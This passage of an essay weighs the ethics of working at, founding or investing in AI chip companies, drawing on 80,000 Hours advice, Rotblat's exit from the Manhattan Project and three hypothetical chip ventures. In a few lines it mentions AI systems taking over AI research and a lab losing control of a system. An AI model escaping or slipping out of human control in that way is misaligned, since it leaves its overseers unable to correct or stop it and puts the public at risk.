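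The evidence behind the advice is thin. 80,000 Hours calls its work a "medium-depth investigation". In mid-2023 it estimated that 3 to 12 full-time workers concerned with existential risk were making hardware-focused forecasts of AI progress, and that another 10 to 20 were working on other kinds of compute governance. The author, Erich Grunewald, got these figures by asking around and counting the people he knew. He worked for a think tank in the field, so he was well informed but had some interest in the field's growth.

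The advice also predates both the Chip Security Act and the argument over selling H20s to China. The 80,000 Hours archive dates it to September 2023 and listed no update as of mid-2026. Grunewald was unsure whether the shortage of experts would last five years.

A companion guide, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), draws on three surveys of people the organisation considers experts. Much of it also applies to Nvidia, according to a note in the guide. 80,000 Hours revised the guide in August 2024 because events had made the organisation more worried about such jobs (Koehler, 2024). It also discloses in the guide that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

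The decision also depends on how soon AGI might arrive. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours discussed scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to decades of little progress. A student who starts a four-year engineering degree now would graduate too late to help in the fastest scenario, but an experienced chip designer could help in any of them.

### The case for joining

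Governments need people who know how chips work, because an official can't learn enough from a briefing paper to judge whether a smuggler could fake a chip's location. A researcher who forecast hardware progress complained, in a reply to the 2021 forum post, that experts' time was hard to get. But an engineer can advise officials without joining a frontier supplier, and one who does join may own shares that make a government reluctant to rely on their advice.

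People inside a company can also push it to behave better. The 2021 post cites advice that founders and very early employees are the ones who have this influence. 80,000 Hours thinks that hoping to change a frontier company's culture shouldn't be a main reason to take a job there. A newcomer would have to persuade colleagues who mostly joined because they believed in the company.

A third argument is that chip engineers earn enough to give a lot away. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, 80,000 Hours calculated from a 2016 charity evaluation that donating $50,000 could save about seven lives. Suppose a chip venture with 500 employees raises the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. That amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, or about 16 for each employee. An engineer who gave $50,000 a year would save 16 lives in a little over two years. If the venture raised the risk by one in 100,000,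 matching each employee's share of the expected deaths would take about 23 years.

This calculation leaves out the good that the chips do, but it also assumes that saving some lives can make up for endangering others. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health law centre at Harvard, published the objection that most people think it would be wrong to bomb a target, knowing that 100 civilians would die, to save 101 others. 80,000 Hours suggests that the benefits of a seriously harmful job should be roughly 100 times as large as the harms. It accepts a much lower ratio when the harm is a side effect, as it would be for a chip engineer, but only if the people at risk have consented.

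Donations may also be too small to make up for the damage. A Wall Street veteran quoted on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog said that the people who packaged risky mortgages would have to give "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm.

### The case against joining

80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that transforms society. It recommends avoiding frontier-company jobs that make models more powerful, including through better hardware, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders.

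One engineer's effect is usually tiny. If a start-up has 40 engineers and one of them is 20% more productive than the person who would otherwise have the job, the team's output rises by 0.5%. If the whole venture brings the supply of compute forward by six days, that engineer accounts for about 43 minutes of that. But an engineer who solves a problem that nobody else could solve may account for nearly all six days. 80,000 Hours points out that companies pay so much because good people are hard to find, so they are harder to replace than they might think.

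An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation about researchers. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would have increased their number by 1/6,000, but that person might learn things very useful for safety. The adviser added that this reasoning doesn't apply to major labs or funders. It doesn't apply well to founders either, since they hire many people.

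A respected person who joins a company also makes it look respectable. 80,000 Hours thinks this effect is greatest when the choice is unusual and the person is well known, as when a prominent safety researcher joins a chip start-up. But if everyone who worries about AI stays away, the industry will be made up of people who don't. A worried engineer can join and still voice those concerns in public, if the employment contract allows it.

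High pay makes it hard to leave, especially when it includes shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen reports having had several milder versions of this conversation. 80,000 Hours advises people in well-paid industry jobs to save more than usual, consider donating everything above a set amount and keep friends outside the company.

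### Is it like working for a tobacco company?

80,000 Hours lists weapons development and marketing and product development for smoking among the jobs that probably do too much harm to justify, even for someone who donates. The organisation says it didn't research the list thoroughly.

Some critics consider frontier AI worse than tobacco, which kills about eight million people a year. An industry with a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone would cause about as many expected deaths. These critics argue that tobacco workers have a worse reputation only because society has had decades to turn against them.

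Others object to judging people by a danger they don't believe in, since many AI workers think a catastrophe is very unlikely. One defender of lab employees pointed out that people who promoted communism in the nineteenth century weren't unusually evil, despite what communist regimes did later. The critics' best answer is that anyone who seeks a powerful job has a duty to examine the arguments against it first.

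The comparison is weaker for engineers who work on general-purpose chips than for those whose product only makes sense for training the largest models.

### Scientists who stayed and one who left

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a popular comparison because many of its scientists also feared what they were making. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined because he thought Hitler might get a bomb first. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and Rotblat left on Christmas Eve.

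In *Rotblat Account*, he wrote that many colleagues who had joined for the same purpose stayed to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the project's scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

When Rotblat left, security officers had compiled a file that falsely accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. According to a 2005 letter in The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was going. His departure therefore had little chance of persuading anyone else at the time, and it didn't stop the bomb. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in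 1995.

There are reasons to be cautious about Rotblat's story. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his account. He is also famous partly for what he achieved afterwards, including a Nobel Prize, so his case isn't typical of people who resign from a project.

Nielsen returned to the subject in *Which Future?* (2026), where he compared Rotblat with another physicist he admires, John Wheeler. Wheeler's brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, and Wheeler regretted that the bomb hadn't come sooner. Nielsen thinks Rotblat was right, but wrote, "I don't have complete certainty." He faced a similar choice himself after taking part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015. He declined any further involvement, a decision he still has doubts about.

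William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he advises anyone in a race to build dangerous technology to write down what would make them stop, and to keep checking whether the rival is really close. He suggests leaving if the people in charge hide important information or nobody can hold them accountable. He also describes a petition in which the physicist Leo Szilard asked President Truman to offer Japan surrender terms before using the bomb. Officials never passed it on to Truman, so even eminent insiders can go unheard.

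Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly. Then he learned that departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, a policy OpenAI dropped after it became public. An engineer should therefore read the exit terms before accepting a job.

Unlike the bomb Rotblat worked on, most chips have many purposes. Rotblat also had a clear reason to leave once Germany gave up its bomb project. A chip engineer's original reason for joining probably won't disappear with a single event, so written conditions for leaving are more useful.

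### What each role can change

A founder decides what to build, which investors to accept and what the charter says, and has the most freedom before taking the first large investment. So a founder should settle the hardest questions early, including which customers the company would refuse. Founders also owe recruits and investors an honest account of the risks, because they rely on the founder's judgement in making their own decisions.

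An engineer has less say over what the company sells but sees things that directors don't, such as a safety limit that is easy to switch off or servers shipped to an odd address. The engineer can refuse a particular task, raise the problem internally or report a suspected crime. Legal protection is patchy. In 2025 California passed whistleblower rules for some employees of companies that train frontier models, but the rules don't cover most chip engineers.

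An investor supplies money and may profit if AI develops faster. Whether declining to invest makes a difference depends mostly on where the money would go. When an investor buys Nvidia shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner, not to Nvidia. Refusing to own the shares hurts the company only if enough people do it to lower the price and make raising money more expensive.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated how much such refusals raise the cost of raising money for companies that socially conscious investors avoid. The increase was less than 0.01 percentage points, according to an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Even with a generous estimate of how many investors take part, it was only 0.08 points. On a $10 billion factory, that is $8 million a year, too little to change most decisions. The effect could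 be larger for a company that makes up as much of the stock market as Nvidia does, but few investors avoid Nvidia for safety reasons. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and using the votes to change the company's policy.

Declining to fund a start-up can matter much more, because the money goes straight to the company. Suppose a chip start-up needs $30 million for its first prototype and has raised $22 million. An investor who withholds the last $8 million may stop the project. But if ten other investors are waiting, the refusal only changes who owns the shares, unless the investor is so respected that refusing makes the others lose confidence. An early investor can also ask for safety terms while the founder still needs the money.

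There is an argument for owning shares in a company one thinks harmful. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, called this "mission hedging". A charity that works on AI safety could own Nvidia shares so that it would have more to spend if AI advanced quickly and its work became more urgent. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy suits only some foundations. Buying new shares in a start-up makes little sense, because the charity would be funding the work it thinks harmful. Mission hedging also gives the charity a financial reason to dislike a slowdown in AI.

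### Three imagined ventures

The same questions can have different answers for different products. The three start-ups in this example are hypothetical, with invented numbers, and the example assumes that the world's supply of new compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

One company makes a cheaper inference chip and sells it to every lab. The chip provides 2% of the world's new AI compute and does 25% more work than rival chips with the same amount of scarce memory. Rivals would have used that memory to provide 1.6%, so the company adds 0.4%, and supply arrives about a day and a half earlier.

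Another makes an interconnect that lets the largest training clusters do 20% more useful work. If those clusters contain 15% of new compute, the total rises by 3%, which is worth about 12 days. But the compute used in frontier training grows fivefold a year, so the largest runs reach any given size sooner by

ln(1.2) / ln(5) = 0.11 years, or about six weeks

The last start-up makes a device that lets an inspector check whether a server took part in an undeclared training run. It adds no compute and slows each server slightly.

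| Question | Inference chip | Interconnect | Verification device |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much supply does it add? | 0.4%, or a day and a half | 3% overall, but six weeks for the largest training runs | None directly, though it could lead to more exports |
| Who buys it? | Every lab and many ordinary businesses | A few frontier labs and their cloud providers | Governments, cloud companies and labs |
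| What does the company know about possible harm? | Little about most buyers, more about labs with large orders | A lot, because the product has few other uses | Whether a buyer wants to check a lab or spy on it |
| How much leverage does it have? | Little, because buyers can choose other chips | A lot, until a rival catches up | Little, unless a law or treaty requires the device |
| What should make it stop? | A lab wants much of the output but won't share its safety results | A customer abandons agreed tests or loses control of a system | A buyer demands secret access, or the company can't fix a serious flaw |

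Many people could work on the inference chip with a clear conscience, since it adds little and most of its buyers have ordinary uses for it. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research would be less comfortable, because those systems would run on inference chips. People could also disagree about selling to every lab, which avoids favouritism but gives up a chance to reward careful labs with earlier deliveries.

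The interconnect is the hardest to defend. By the earlier break-even calculation, gaining six weeks benefits people now alive only if it raises the chance of everyone dying by less than about 0.04 percentage points. If a year of preparation removes a tenth of the risk, as in the earlier example, the interconnect adds about 0.01 points to a total risk of 1% and 0.11 points to one of 10%. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% could therefore accept the job, but someone who puts it at 10% should refuse. Anyone persuaded by the compute-overhang argument might count the six weeks as a benefit.

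A founder who chose to build the interconnect for safety reasons would need to put binding conditions in the first sales contracts, while the company had strong leverage over buyers. An engineer could ask to see those conditions before joining, and an early investor could insist on them. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb would still count against any of the three taking part, because the product's main effect is to speed up frontier training.

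The verification device fits 80,000 Hours' advice best, but it has risks. Nielsen points out that surveillance has helped make fire, aviation and nuclear technology safer, but that it also gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He favours designs with technical protections that don't require people to trust whoever is in charge. The device could also increase the supply of compute in places where it is hard to send an inspector, because a government that trusts it might approve chip exports it would otherwise have blocked.

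Even people who agree on these risks could disagree about funding the device. Until a law or treaty requires it, the company may have few customers, and investors looking for a quick profit will probably stay away. An investor who cares about safety could therefore make more difference here than with either of the other two, but would also be more likely to lose the money.
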